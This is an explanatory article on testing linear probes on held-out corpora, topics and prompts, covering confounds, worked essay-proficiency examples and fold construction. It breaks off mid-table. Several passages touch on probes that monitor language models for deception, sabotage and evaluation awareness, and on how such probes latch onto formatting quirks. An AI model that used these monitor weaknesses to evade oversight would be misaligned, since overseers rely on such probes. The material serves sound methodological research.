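# Testing probes on held-out corpora and topics to detect spurious correlations

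## What a probe is and why a random split can hide a confound

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of what the network is processing. With a language model, the property might be whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or how well a text's writer knows English. Training changes the probe but not the language model. Probes often need only a few hundred labelled examples, and they can detect information that a model leaves out of its written answers. Tsatsos (2026) recounts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that safety researchers have used probes to detect false statements, deceptive responses and deliberately sabotaged models that are about to misbehave.

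A probe can score well without having learned the property it is meant to detect. Suppose most of the harmful requests in the training data come from one website and most of the harmless ones from another. The probe can then score well by telling the websites apart. Fresh examples from the same two websites will not expose the mistake, because the website still predicts the label. Examples from a third source might expose it. Researchers therefore also test probes on whole corpora (collections of texts), topics or prompts that they kept out of the training data, and compare the result with the ordinary test score.

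### Activations, layers and the linear probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that is the running sum of the outputs of all the layers so far. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 entries in the four models that Tsatsos studied. To build a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs each labelled text through the model and stores one vector per text. Tsatsos averages the vectors of the last eight tokens, while others use only the final token's vector.

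Most probes are linear. A linear probe consists of a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each entry of the activation vector *x*, a single number *b* called the bias, and a threshold. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

If the score exceeds the threshold, the probe assigns the positive label, "harmful". Logistic regression, the usual training method, picks *w* and *b* so that the score estimates the log-odds of that label, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of "harmful" divided by the probability of "harmless". The default threshold is zero because the two labels are equally likely at that score. The vector *w* is a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the score depends only on how far an activation lies along it, so moving the activation at right angles to *w* doesn't change the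 score.

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold. Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the probe ranks the two classes the wrong way round.

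Researchers have drawn broad conclusions from probe scores. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probes their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error on ImageNet photographs fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they listed, dropping at almost every step. They took this to show that each layer makes the classes easier for a linear classifier to separate. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, surveyed the language studies that followed. Researchers in those studies took a high score as a sign that the representation was good, or that the information in it was readable or extractable. They took a low score as a sign that the property was missing or unusable. They often didn't define these terms.

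Linear probes are especially appealing because, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues, they succeed only if a single direction separates the classes, whereas a more flexible classifier could succeed by drawing complicated boundaries that match no interpretable direction in the model. Belinkov cautions that even when a linear probe succeeds, the model may not use the information in its own predictions. A more basic doubt is whether the direction has anything to do with the property the researcher had in mind.

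### Construct and confound

The construct is the property that a researcher wants the probe to measure, such as truthfulness or language proficiency. A confound is another property that is correlated with the label in the data and that the probe can use instead, such as a text's topic, length or source website, or the format of the prompt. The correlation between confound and label is spurious if it holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) gives a medical example. Clinics often record patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, so a system trained on the recordings can learn to distinguish the rooms instead of detecting the illness. The paper describes a check in which a classifier is trained on only the silent parts of the audio. If it beats chance, something in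 the recordings other than speech predicts the diagnosis.

A probe can pick up on many confounds, since a single activation vector carries traces of topic, style and source. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *OOD-Probe*, trained probes on networks from 22 training algorithms to predict an image's domain, such as photograph, cartoon or sketch. Many of the algorithms were designed to make networks insensitive to domain, but the probes still did much better than guessing in most of the tests.

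*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) measured how far a probe can get on confounds alone in an image network. For each of 148 kinds of object, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then trained a second probe whose positive examples were images the first had wrongly flagged, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had fired on, so the second probe never saw a horse labelled as one. These second probes still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, against 81% for the ordinary ones. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction; the probes for "sink" and "toilet" reached only 0.44. Some of this similarity may come from features the objects really share, as a donkey does with a horse, but 81% accuracy alone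 is little evidence that a probe has found the object itself.

### Random splits and held-out groups

A probe should not be judged on the examples it was trained on. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, a probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Researchers therefore set some examples aside for testing. A random split chooses these without regard to where they came from, so the training and test sets follow the same distribution. Testing on such a split is called in-distribution or IID evaluation. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this process by dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four.

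*From Behavior to Mechanism* adds a second safeguard, which is to shuffle the labels 200 times and rerun the whole procedure each time to see how well it scores on meaningless labels. Both safeguards detect a probe that has merely memorised its examples, but neither detects a confound. The topic of a text predicts its label in the test part just as it did in the training part. Shuffling breaks every link with the labels, including the topic's, so a probe that relies only on topic will still score well above the shuffled runs. Ferrer and colleagues make the general point that training and test data from one dataset share its spurious correlations, so the results will look fine.

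The alternative to a random split is to split the data by group. A group is a set of examples that the researcher keeps together when splitting, such as all the examples from one corpus, topic, prompt or category. In a held-out-group test, the researcher trains the probe on some groups and scores it on others, which makes this an out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation. With several groups, the researcher can hold out each in turn and train on the rest, which is called leave-one-group-out cross-validation. The generalisation gap is the score under a random split minus the score on held-out groups.

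### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that separates essays by advanced learners of English from essays by beginners, and has equal numbers of each. Suppose also that the activations contain only two yes-or-no features. The first, varied sentence structure, belongs to the construct and agrees with the label in 75% of the essays. The second, the topic, agrees with the label in 95% of the essays, because in this corpus 95% of the advanced learners wrote about politics and 95% of the beginners wrote about their families. Among essays with the same label, the two features vary independently. Let *c* (construct) and *t* (topic) each equal +1 when the feature points to "advanced" and −1 when it points to "beginner".

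Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, and a feature that agrees with the label with probability *p* deserves a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This gives

- for the construct, ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10
- for the topic, ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

and the best possible score is 1.10*c* + 2.94*t*. The bias is zero because the classes are of equal size.

When the features disagree, the probe's label follows the topic. An essay about politics in monotonous sentences scores about +1.85 (−1.10 + 2.94, with both terms rounded), so the probe labels it advanced. A well-built essay about somebody's family scores −1.85, so the probe labels it a beginner's. The construct changes only the probe's confidence, which is 86% when the features conflict and 98% when they agree. The probe is therefore right whenever the topic predicts the correct level, and its accuracy on a random split is 95%.

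The probe was trained correctly. No classifier with these two features can beat 95% on this corpus, and the probe will also score about 95% on further essays from the same corpus. But that figure doesn't measure how well the probe detects proficiency.

If we test the same probe, unchanged, on a new corpus where sentence structure still agrees with the label 75% of the time, its accuracy depends entirely on how topics correspond to labels in that corpus.

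| Topic agrees with label in the new corpus | Accuracy of the probe | AUC of the probe | Accuracy of a construct-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.63 | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.28 | 75% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.97 | 75% |

In the first held-out corpus, teachers set both topics at every level, and the probe's accuracy is no better than chance. Its AUC stays above 0.5 because its small weight on the construct still ranks essays on the same topic in roughly the right order. In the second, most beginners summarised a news story about politics while the advanced learners mostly wrote about home, and the probe misclassifies four out of five essays. The third has the same pattern as the training corpus, so the generalisation gap is zero and the test does not reveal that the probe still relies on topic. Topic is then a shared confound, meaning that it is correlated with the label in the same way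 in every available group.

A probe that used only the construct would score 75% on every test, including the random split. The probe that relies on topic would score 20 points higher on the random split, so a researcher who chose between the two by random-split accuracy would pick the one that relies on topic.

A random split estimates a probe's performance on more data from the same mixture of sources and topics, while a held-out group estimates its performance on a new source. The held-out result depends on any link between topic and label in that source, and a single source may be unusually easy or hard by chance.

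Real activations hold far more than two features, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose the probe has three independent construct features, each of which agrees with the label 75% of the time. When all three point the same way, they contribute 3.30, enough to overrule the topic. Accuracy on the random split rises only from 95% to 95.6%. On the corpus where topic is uninformative, it rises from 50% to about 70%, still short of the 84% that a majority vote of the three features would reach on any of these corpora. A probe can therefore get much better at measuring the construct with almost no change in its random-split accuracy.

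Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests show a milder version of this on real data. They were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the harmless ones deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). When Tsatsos held out each type of prompt in turn, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 across four models. It was 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that other people built with a different method. The false alarms suggest a reason for the drop. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. The higher scores also came from testing on held-out groups, but those groups all belonged to the same dataset as the training prompts.

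### Which of two features a probe adopts

A probe can rely on a confound even when the confound predicts the label less well than the intended feature, unlike the topic in the essay example. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) shows this with simulated data. A core feature identifies the label almost perfectly, while a spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in a new environment. The spurious feature has five times the scale of the core feature, and the data include many pure noise features. With 1,000 training examples, ordinary logistic regression relied on the spurious feature, used the noise to memorise the 10% of cases that the spurious feature got wrong, and failed in the new environment.

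This happens because many weight vectors fit the data, and training favours small weights by penalising their squares. If the activations spread five times as widely along one direction as along another, a weight one fifth the size moves the score just as far and incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty. The probe can therefore use the directions in which activations vary most while incurring little penalty.

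When two features always occur together in the training data, it is possible to predict which one a probe will learn. For example, if all the code in the training set contains Spanish text and all the prose is English, a probe for "code" may have learned to detect Spanish instead. Testing the probe on Spanish prose shows which feature it learned. Researchers studied 1,326 pairings of 37 binary text features on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They found that they could give each feature a number, its *feature strength*, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the probe follows and how firmly. The predicted feature was correct for 96.5% of the pairs they had left out when fitting the strengths.

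Feature strength turned out to be, to a good approximation, the distance by which a feature moves the average activation, and a short calculation shows why it should be. Let *u* be the shift in the average activation when the first feature is present rather than absent, and *v* the shift for the second. In the training data the two always occur together, so the class averages differ by *u* + *v*, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly that way. A test text with the first feature but not the second sits at (*u* − *v*)/2 from the midpoint. Its score is

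(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*)/2 = (|*u*|² − |*v*|²)/2

which is positive if *u* is the longer vector and negative if *v* is. The probe follows the feature with the bigger footprint.

The ranking is worrying for safety work because lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features. The strongest included the language of the text and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits), both of which mark a passage from beginning to end. Rewriting passages so that every sentence was a blatant lie had little effect on the probes. The experiments are artificial because a language model wrote the passages to order and the confound matches the label perfectly, which is rare in real datasets. Still, the results suggest that when deception and a formatting quirk both match the labels, a probe trained to detect deception will tend to learn the quirk.

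### Where the test comes from

Medical researchers encountered this problem before probing researchers did. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two Parkinson's patients who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten records per person and a random split, a classifier can recognise each person by speed and score 100%. If whole people are held out instead, the score falls to about 50%. On real phone-sensor data from up to 30 people, a classifier of everyday activities had an error rate of 2% under random splits. On people it had not seen, the error rate started at 27% and fell to about 7% as more people were added to the training set. Of 62 clinical papers that Saeb and colleagues reviewed, 28 had split by record. In a set of commentaries on that article, Little,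 Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, suggest running both kinds of split, since an unexpected difference between the results may point to a confound. They also describe holding out entire imaging sites. The same logic applies to hospitals. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems.

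Machine-learning researchers call this procedure leave-one-domain-out testing and usually cite *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that work on detecting prompt attacks had not adopted the practice of holding out whole datasets. Early probing studies also mostly trained and tested within one collection. Alain and Bengio tested their probes on unseen images from the same datasets they had trained on, and Belinkov wrote in 2021 that the effect of the probing dataset was not well studied. Practice in 2026 is mixed. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) keeps all attempts at one problem in the same fold, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* leaves out one type of error at a time, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses ordinary five-fold splits. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026)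 trains on a single dataset of role-played deception and tests on three others.

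## Choosing what to hold out: corpus, topic or prompt

A held-out-group test detects only confounds that differ between the groups. When Tsatsos held out types of prompt within one dataset, for example, the probes could still use anything peculiar to that dataset. A researcher therefore needs to identify the suspected confound first and then hold out the unit at which it varies, such as whole websites to test whether a probe recognises the website a text came from, or whole topics to test whether it recognises the subject matter.

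Suppose a corpus of learners' essays covers ten topics, and advanced learners write longer essays on all ten. Holding out one topic stops the probe from using that topic's vocabulary, but the probe can still use length, which predicts the label in the held-out topic as well as in the other nine.

| Unit held out | Confounds this can expose | Confounds that remain in both training and test data |
|---|---|---|
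| Corpus | source, method of collection, formatting, one team's labelling habits | anything that all the corpora share, such as longer texts in one class |
| Topic | names and vocabulary tied to one subject | source, formatting, and style that goes with the label in every topic |
| Prompt or template | the wording placed around each example | the topic and source of the text inside the template |
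| Scenario type | the setting and events of a story | the roles that characters play, the author's style |
| Broad category | vocabulary that several related topics share | the source and format of the dataset |

Holding out a corpus usually changes the topics, prompts and formatting all at once. This makes the test demanding, but a drop in the probe's performance doesn't show which change caused it. Holding out a smaller unit narrows down the cause but can miss more spurious correlations. In work on malicious prompts, for instance, a researcher can hold out one category of attack while keeping every dataset in training, and the probe can still distinguish the datasets by their format.

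Each group should also contain both labels. In the essay corpus of the earlier worked example, advanced learners wrote 95% of the essays about politics and beginners wrote 95% of those about family. A probe trained only on the family essays can't use topic, which never varies there, so it learns sentence structure. Because beginners wrote nearly all of those essays, it also learns a bias of ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.94, which the sentence-structure weight of 1.10 can't outweigh. The probe therefore labels every politics essay as a beginner's, and its accuracy on them is 5%. Its AUC on the same essays is 0.75, equal to that of a probe trained without the confound, so the low accuracy comes entirely from the change in the proportion of advanced learners.

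### Topics

An early study of how probes cope with new topics is by Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*. They used 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy, where a topic was simply the search query that had turned up the arguments. They trained linear probes for four tasks on this material:

- parts of speech, such as noun or verb
- dependencies, meaning the grammatical relation between two words
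- named entities, such as people, organisations and sums of money
- stance, meaning whether an argument is for, against or neutral towards its topic.

Annotation software supplied the labels for the first three tasks. The researchers compared random splits with splits that kept the training and test topics separate. Both kinds of split had the same number of examples, so a smaller training set did not put the topic splits at a disadvantage.

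They scored the probes by macro-F1. For a single label, precision *P* is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. These are the averages over eight language models, all of them small and old by current standards:

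| Task | Random split | Held-out topics | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 65.9 | 65.4 | 0.5 |
| Dependencies | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 |
| Named entities | 46.3 | 41.8 | 4.5 |
| Stance | 52.9 | 41.9 | 11.0 |

Guessing the three stance labels in proportion to their frequency would score about 33, so the drop for stance removed more than half of the probes' margin over guessing. On a second dataset of 51,284 tweets about five financial topics, stance scores again fell the most, by 9.5 points, while named-entity scores fell by only 0.9.

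Waldis and colleagues see topic-specific vocabulary as a main reason for the gap. They measure how far a word *w* belongs to one topic by comparing its odds inside and outside each topic *t* and taking the largest result:

*r*(*w*) = max over *t* of log [odds of *w* in *t* / odds of *w* in the other topics]

A word's odds are its count divided by the count of all other words. "Marijuana", "uranium" and "cloning" get high values, but "some" and "while" do not. If most of the arguments that mention uranium oppose nuclear energy, a stance probe can learn to treat the word as a sign of opposition, which doesn't help it classify arguments about guns. Nouns behave much the same way across topics.

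A held-out topic also brings more words that were not in the training data. Under random splits, 35% of the named entities in the test data were new, compared with 49% when topics were held out. The probes did worse on new entities under both kinds of split, but the larger share of new entities explains only a little of the drop. For the five models with a breakdown, the published averages imply that scores fell by about 3.5 points on entities seen in training and by about 3.8 points on new ones. Part of the drop may occur because some labels cluster in particular topics. More than half of the sums of money came from one topic, so holding out that topic removed most of the training examples for that label.

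To test the role of vocabulary more directly, the researchers identified the directions in the activations that predicted a word's topic-specificity, removed them, and retrained the probes. Some models' scores fell sharply, by as much as 34.6 points for part-of-speech probes on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. Others barely changed, and the dependency score for BART rose by 3.2 points. Where removing topic information lowered scores, removing random information also lowered them somewhat, so not all of the loss was due to topic.

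The choice of split can reverse a comparison between models. On stance detection, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters beat ALBERT, which has 12 million, by 66.8 to 54.8 under random splits, but ALBERT was slightly ahead on held-out topics, by 45.9 to 44.2. Testing only on random splits would have missed that the larger model's activations were better only for topics in the probe's training data.

### Categories and scenario types

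Testing on held-out groups is especially important when the dataset is small. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows this with probes for political sensitivity. The dataset has 24 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China and 24 matched questions on other subjects. The probes reached 100% accuracy on their training data in all nine models, at every layer tested. With so few examples, this accuracy is not evidence that the probes detect political sensitivity, because probes for food versus technology did equally well, and so did probes trained on shuffled labels.

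Frank then held out each of six categories in turn: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, Hong Kong, and COVID. Average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models, although Frank chose that layer using the same held-out results. Accuracy was lower on some individual categories, such as Xinjiang in DeepSeek-R1 (75%) and Tiananmen in GLM-4 (81%). In Qwen3-8B, the probes classified Tiananmen and COVID perfectly by the third layer, but their accuracy on Tibet was only 62.5% a few layers later and rose to 87.5% by layer 12.

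Differences between such small groups are unreliable. The category sizes that Frank lists add up to 24 questions instead of 48, but the reported accuracies fit groups twice the listed size. If the groups were that large, Qwen3-8B's average of 97.9% means it got one of 48 questions wrong, so it doesn't really differ from the three models with perfect scores.

Frank concludes that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. The test rules out a probe that has only memorised words like "Tibet", but a probe that detects Chinese politics would also pass, because the sensitive questions all concern the Chinese Communist Party and the controls don't. Holding out different categories from these six can't separate the two explanations. That would require uncontroversial questions about Chinese politics or sensitive questions about other countries.

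Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, held out types of story instead. They trained probes for five properties that affect how much people blame somebody for a bad outcome: whether the person acted intentionally, acted voluntarily, could foresee the outcome, could prevent it, and had a duty to prevent it. The researchers sorted the 11 story templates into eight groups, putting templates that shared a setting together. For example, one group contained three templates about an office accident, involving colleagues, an intern and a supervisor, and a boss giving orders. If these had been in separate groups, a probe tested on the intern's accident could have used what it had learned about office accidents from the other two templates.

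Holding out these groups controls for the setting but not for the characters' roles. When Yu and colleagues hold out the story about a gunman who receives an order to fire, the training data still contain a military strike with the same chain of command. The templates also fix some properties by role. A supervisor always has a duty to prevent harm, so a probe for duty can succeed by recognising supervisors. Duty was in fact one of the two easiest properties to read from the activations, with scores approaching 90% in the larger models, where chance is 50%. Holding out a whole kind of relationship, such as every chain of command, would better test whether the probe relies on roles.

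The published scores also mix two kinds of evaluation. The researchers split a second set of stories, adapted from Reddit posts, at random, and their main results pool the predictions from both sets. The pooled scores therefore don't show how well the probes did on unfamiliar settings alone. A more useful check compared the probes with a classifier that used only short character sequences from the story text. In the three larger models, the probes beat this classifier at most layers, so the activations contained information that those sequences did not supply. The advantage was less consistent in the two smaller models.

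### The prompt

Researchers often put the same instructions around every example, and a random split never varies them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much these instructions matter for probes of evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The direction of such a probe is usually the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation minus the average on prompts that describe ordinary use.

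Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed each pair around the same task texts. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs of wordings, the similarity was only 0.37. Holding out tasks at random would therefore have made the direction look almost perfectly stable, although much of it came from the wording.

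The wording also changed whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise with model size. Noël scored every direction on the same 400 test items by how far its AUC was from 0.5 at the best layer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 pairs of wordings giving a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. One announcement of a monitored trial gave +0.94 when Noël contrasted it with an agent halfway through a job, and −0.82 when he contrasted it with a private chat. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises with size, and both results fall within this range.

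Four models are very few for a correlation, but chance in the choice of test items doesn't explain the spread. When Noël split the items in half, the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78 across the 36 pairs. Two other families of models also produced trends in both directions. Comparisons between models would improve a good deal with more wordings but barely with more test items. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine pairs of wordings, rather than the one pair currently used, even if models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

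Noël compared directions built from different prompts but did not run a leave-one-prompt-out test. Each prompt has two parts, so a researcher who held out a single pair of wordings would still train on both halves in other pairs. To keep both halves new, the researcher would have to drop every pair that contains either one, leaving 25 of the 36 pairs for training.

Changing the wording around the training examples doesn't fix a flawed test set. In Noël's test set, the "evaluation" items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" items were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. A probe could therefore do well on these items under all 36 pairs of wordings by detecting multiple-choice questions. Noël also built directions from the data behind one of the earlier studies after randomly swapping which member of each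 training pair counted as positive. These meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

### Finding topics without labels

Many text collections have no topic labels. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) started with 79,658 searches that patients had typed into a Czech cancer centre's website. They wanted to grade each query from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity. Their probes took as input the output of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. These vectors mostly capture subject matter, so a probe could easily learn to rate queries about metastases as urgent and queries about parking as not urgent.

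The researchers grouped the queries with a clustering program, which produced 1,889 clusters, and put each cluster they used into just one of the training, validation and test sets. They also changed how they trained the probe. Where possible, they paired a high-risk query with a low-risk one from the same cluster and subtracted one vector from the other. If a vector is roughly the sum of a topic part and a risk part, then

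(topic + high risk) − (topic + low risk) = high risk − low risk

and the topic cancels. The average of these differences is the probe's direction. Pairing discourages the probe from learning topic in the first place, while the cluster split tests whether it did.

This worked fairly well for the two kinds of urgency. Topic accounted for 12% of the variation in medical urgency scores and 22% in psychological urgency scores. Řeháček and colleagues measured the probes' agreement with oncologists by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most. On about 90 real queries, the probes reached 0.65 for medical and 0.81 for psychological urgency, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 between two oncologists. The probes' figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same queries to pick the best embedding model and instructions.

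The probe for topic sensitivity mainly learned to separate clinical questions from administrative ones. Sensitivity depends on the subject by definition, so a question about prognosis is sensitive however calmly a patient phrases it. The researchers had no sensitive and harmless queries on the same topic to pair, so they compared most of the sensitive queries with the average of all the harmless ones, which were largely administrative. With this comparison, topic accounted for 81% of the variation in scores. Researchers can't remove topic as a confound when it is part of what the probe is meant to measure. Holding out topics can still show whether the probe recognises sensitive subjects absent from its training data, but a drop in performance would not be evidence that it had learned the wrong thing.

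Holding out clusters doesn't reveal confounds that appear across clusters. The search logs contained only 28 queries with the highest grade for medical urgency and two with the highest grade for psychological urgency, and the researchers saved all of these for evaluation. For training, they had a language model rewrite ordinary queries as urgent ones. These rewritten queries appear across the clusters, so a probe could learn to detect the rewriting and still do well on held-out clusters. Testing on real queries is a better safeguard. The medical urgency probe agreed with the oncologists about equally well on real and synthetic queries (0.65 and 0.63), which suggests it wasn't relying much on the style of the synthetic ones.

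The size of the clusters matters too. Nearly 1,900 clusters is a very fine division of a single hospital's website, so a held-out cluster about one kind of metastasis may closely resemble a training cluster about another. A researcher can check for this by reading the held-out clusters next to their nearest training clusters, and merging similar clusters and running the test again. If the score falls after merging, the first split was too fine.

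### Checks before splitting

Even well-chosen groups can leak into each other. Benchmarks often borrow examples from older ones, so the same text may appear in two corpora, sometimes with small changes. Searching for exact matches finds verbatim copies, and comparing word sequences or embeddings finds many of the altered ones, though translations need separate attention. Every story in the social-attribution study exists in Chinese and English, so Yu and colleagues trained separate probes for each language to keep translations of test stories out of the training data. Leakage sometimes has little effect. Five of Noël's 400 test items repeated the text of another, and keeping the repeats together changed the word-counting classifier's AUC only from 0.994 to 0.993.

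Datasets with different names may also share a template, a generating model or a set of source documents. If the suspected confound is the template, datasets that share one belong in the same group. If dataset A shares a template with B, and B shares another with C, all three belong together. This can leave only a few groups, but ten datasets built from three templates offer only three independent tests of whether a probe depends on the template.

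Groups can also be so broad that the label means different things in each. An essay labeled "advanced" in a corpus by twelve-year-olds might count as elementary in a corpus by university applicants, so a probe that measures proficiency well could still fail when trained on one corpus and tested on the other. Stance may have this problem to a lesser degree, since supporting gun control and supporting nuclear energy have less in common than two nouns do. Before holding out groups this different, it helps to have the same person relabel a sample from each by a single standard.

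Where the data allow it, a researcher can hold out prompts, topics and whole corpora in turn and see where the score drops. If a probe does as well on held-out topics within a corpus as on random splits, but fails on other corpora, topic vocabulary is an unlikely cause. Formatting, collection method and labelling standard are more likely causes, because they differ between corpora but stay the same across topics within a corpus.

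## Building the folds and choosing the probe's settings

Once a researcher has decided which unit to hold out, leave-one-group-out cross-validation runs one pass, or fold, for each group. The test is easy to spoil because information about the held-out group can reach the probe through the training examples, the scaling of the activations, or the choice of layer.

### The procedure

1. Give every example a group label. Near-copies, translations and multiple activations from one text all get the same label. *When Benchmarks Lie*, for instance, merges two password-extraction datasets because they use the same system prompt.
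2. Set aside all the examples in one group, *i*.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each activation entry on the remaining groups only, and use them to put the entries on a common scale. Fit any dimension reduction on the same groups.
4. Choose the layer, token position, penalty and threshold without using group *i*. Decide beforehand how to break ties, for example in favour of the earlier layer.
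5. Train the probe with these settings on all the remaining groups.
6. Apply the stored scaling, the probe and the threshold to group *i* unchanged, and save the prediction for every example.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until each group has been held out once.

If *D* is the full data, *D*ᵢ the data in group *i*, and *M* a metric such as accuracy, the score of group *i* is

scoreᵢ = *M*(*f*₍*D* ∖ *D*ᵢ₎, *D*ᵢ)

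where *f*₍*D* ∖ *D*ᵢ₎ is the probe trained on everything except group *i*. With nine corpora this gives nine scores from nine different probes. Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, point out that these models serve only for evaluation, and that the model for actual use comes from retraining on all the groups. The folds may also settle on different layers or penalties. In that case, as Ferrer and colleagues explain, the result describes a method of building probes and not one fixed setting.

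When there are hundreds of groups, it is cheaper to hold out several complete groups per fold.

### What happens when a split ignores the groups

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate the first step with an example about EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Thirty people, half of them with some condition, each contribute 20 short stretches of recording, for 600 examples in total. Ten-fold cross-validation that assigns the stretches at random gives 18 errors, or 97.0% accuracy. Holding out all of one person's stretches at a time gives 174 errors, or 71.0% accuracy, with accuracy for individual people ranging from 50% to 95%.

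The random split lets a classifier recognise people, as in the walking-speed example of Saeb and colleagues, but here by the baseline of their recordings. Baygin and colleagues set the error counts in their example by hand for teaching, so the 26-point gap is not a measurement. The phone-sensor study described earlier found the same pattern in real data.

More folds don't solve the problem. Leaving out a single stretch at a time would still leave 19 others from the same person in training. Nor do 600 stretches amount to 600 independent examples. If *N* is the number of examples, *m* the number per person and ρ the correlation between examples from one person, the effective sample size is roughly

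*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6 this is 600/12.4, or about 48. A probe trained on one activation vector per token has the same problem if the researcher splits the vectors at random, because tokens from one text end up on both sides of the split.

### Scaling and dimension reduction

Scaling the data before splitting it can leak information, even though scaling uses no labels. In another constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, 240 recordings come from four batches with different average signals, and the share of positive cases rises from 25% in the first batch to 75% in the last. Scaling all the recordings together before the split gives 88.3% accuracy, compared with 82.5% when each fold computes the scaling from its own training data. The effect may be negligible in a large, uniform dataset, but corpora are rarely uniform. Including a held-out corpus in the common mean makes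 its scaled data less unusual than data from a truly new corpus would be.

Steps that do use the labels can cause much greater damage. For example, a researcher might, before splitting the data, keep only the activation entries that correlate best with the label. The guide's example has 10,000 features of pure noise and 60 random labels, so no classifier can really beat 50%. Selecting features before the split gives 93.3% accuracy, while selecting them within each training fold gives 51.7%.

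### Why the held-out group can't choose the settings

When a layer is picked for having the best held-out score, that score overstates the layer's true performance, partly because of luck. Baygin and colleagues imagine 50 candidate models that all have a true accuracy of 86%, tested on the same 200 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will average 91.2%.

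Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and chance raises the highest score by less. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, the expected excess is multiplied by about √(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32, which reduces it from 5.2 points to 1.6.

A setting can also genuinely suit the held-out group, but in a way nobody could have known without that group's labels. The threshold is the clearest example. If a researcher took the earlier essay probe, trained only on family essays, and lowered its threshold until it labelled every politics essay "advanced", its accuracy on those essays would rise from 5% to 95%. The probe would still rank the essays exactly as before.

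### Three ways to choose

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) compares three ways of choosing settings for image classifiers. The methods carry over directly to probes.

| Method | Data used to choose the settings | Effect on the held-out score |
|---|---|---|
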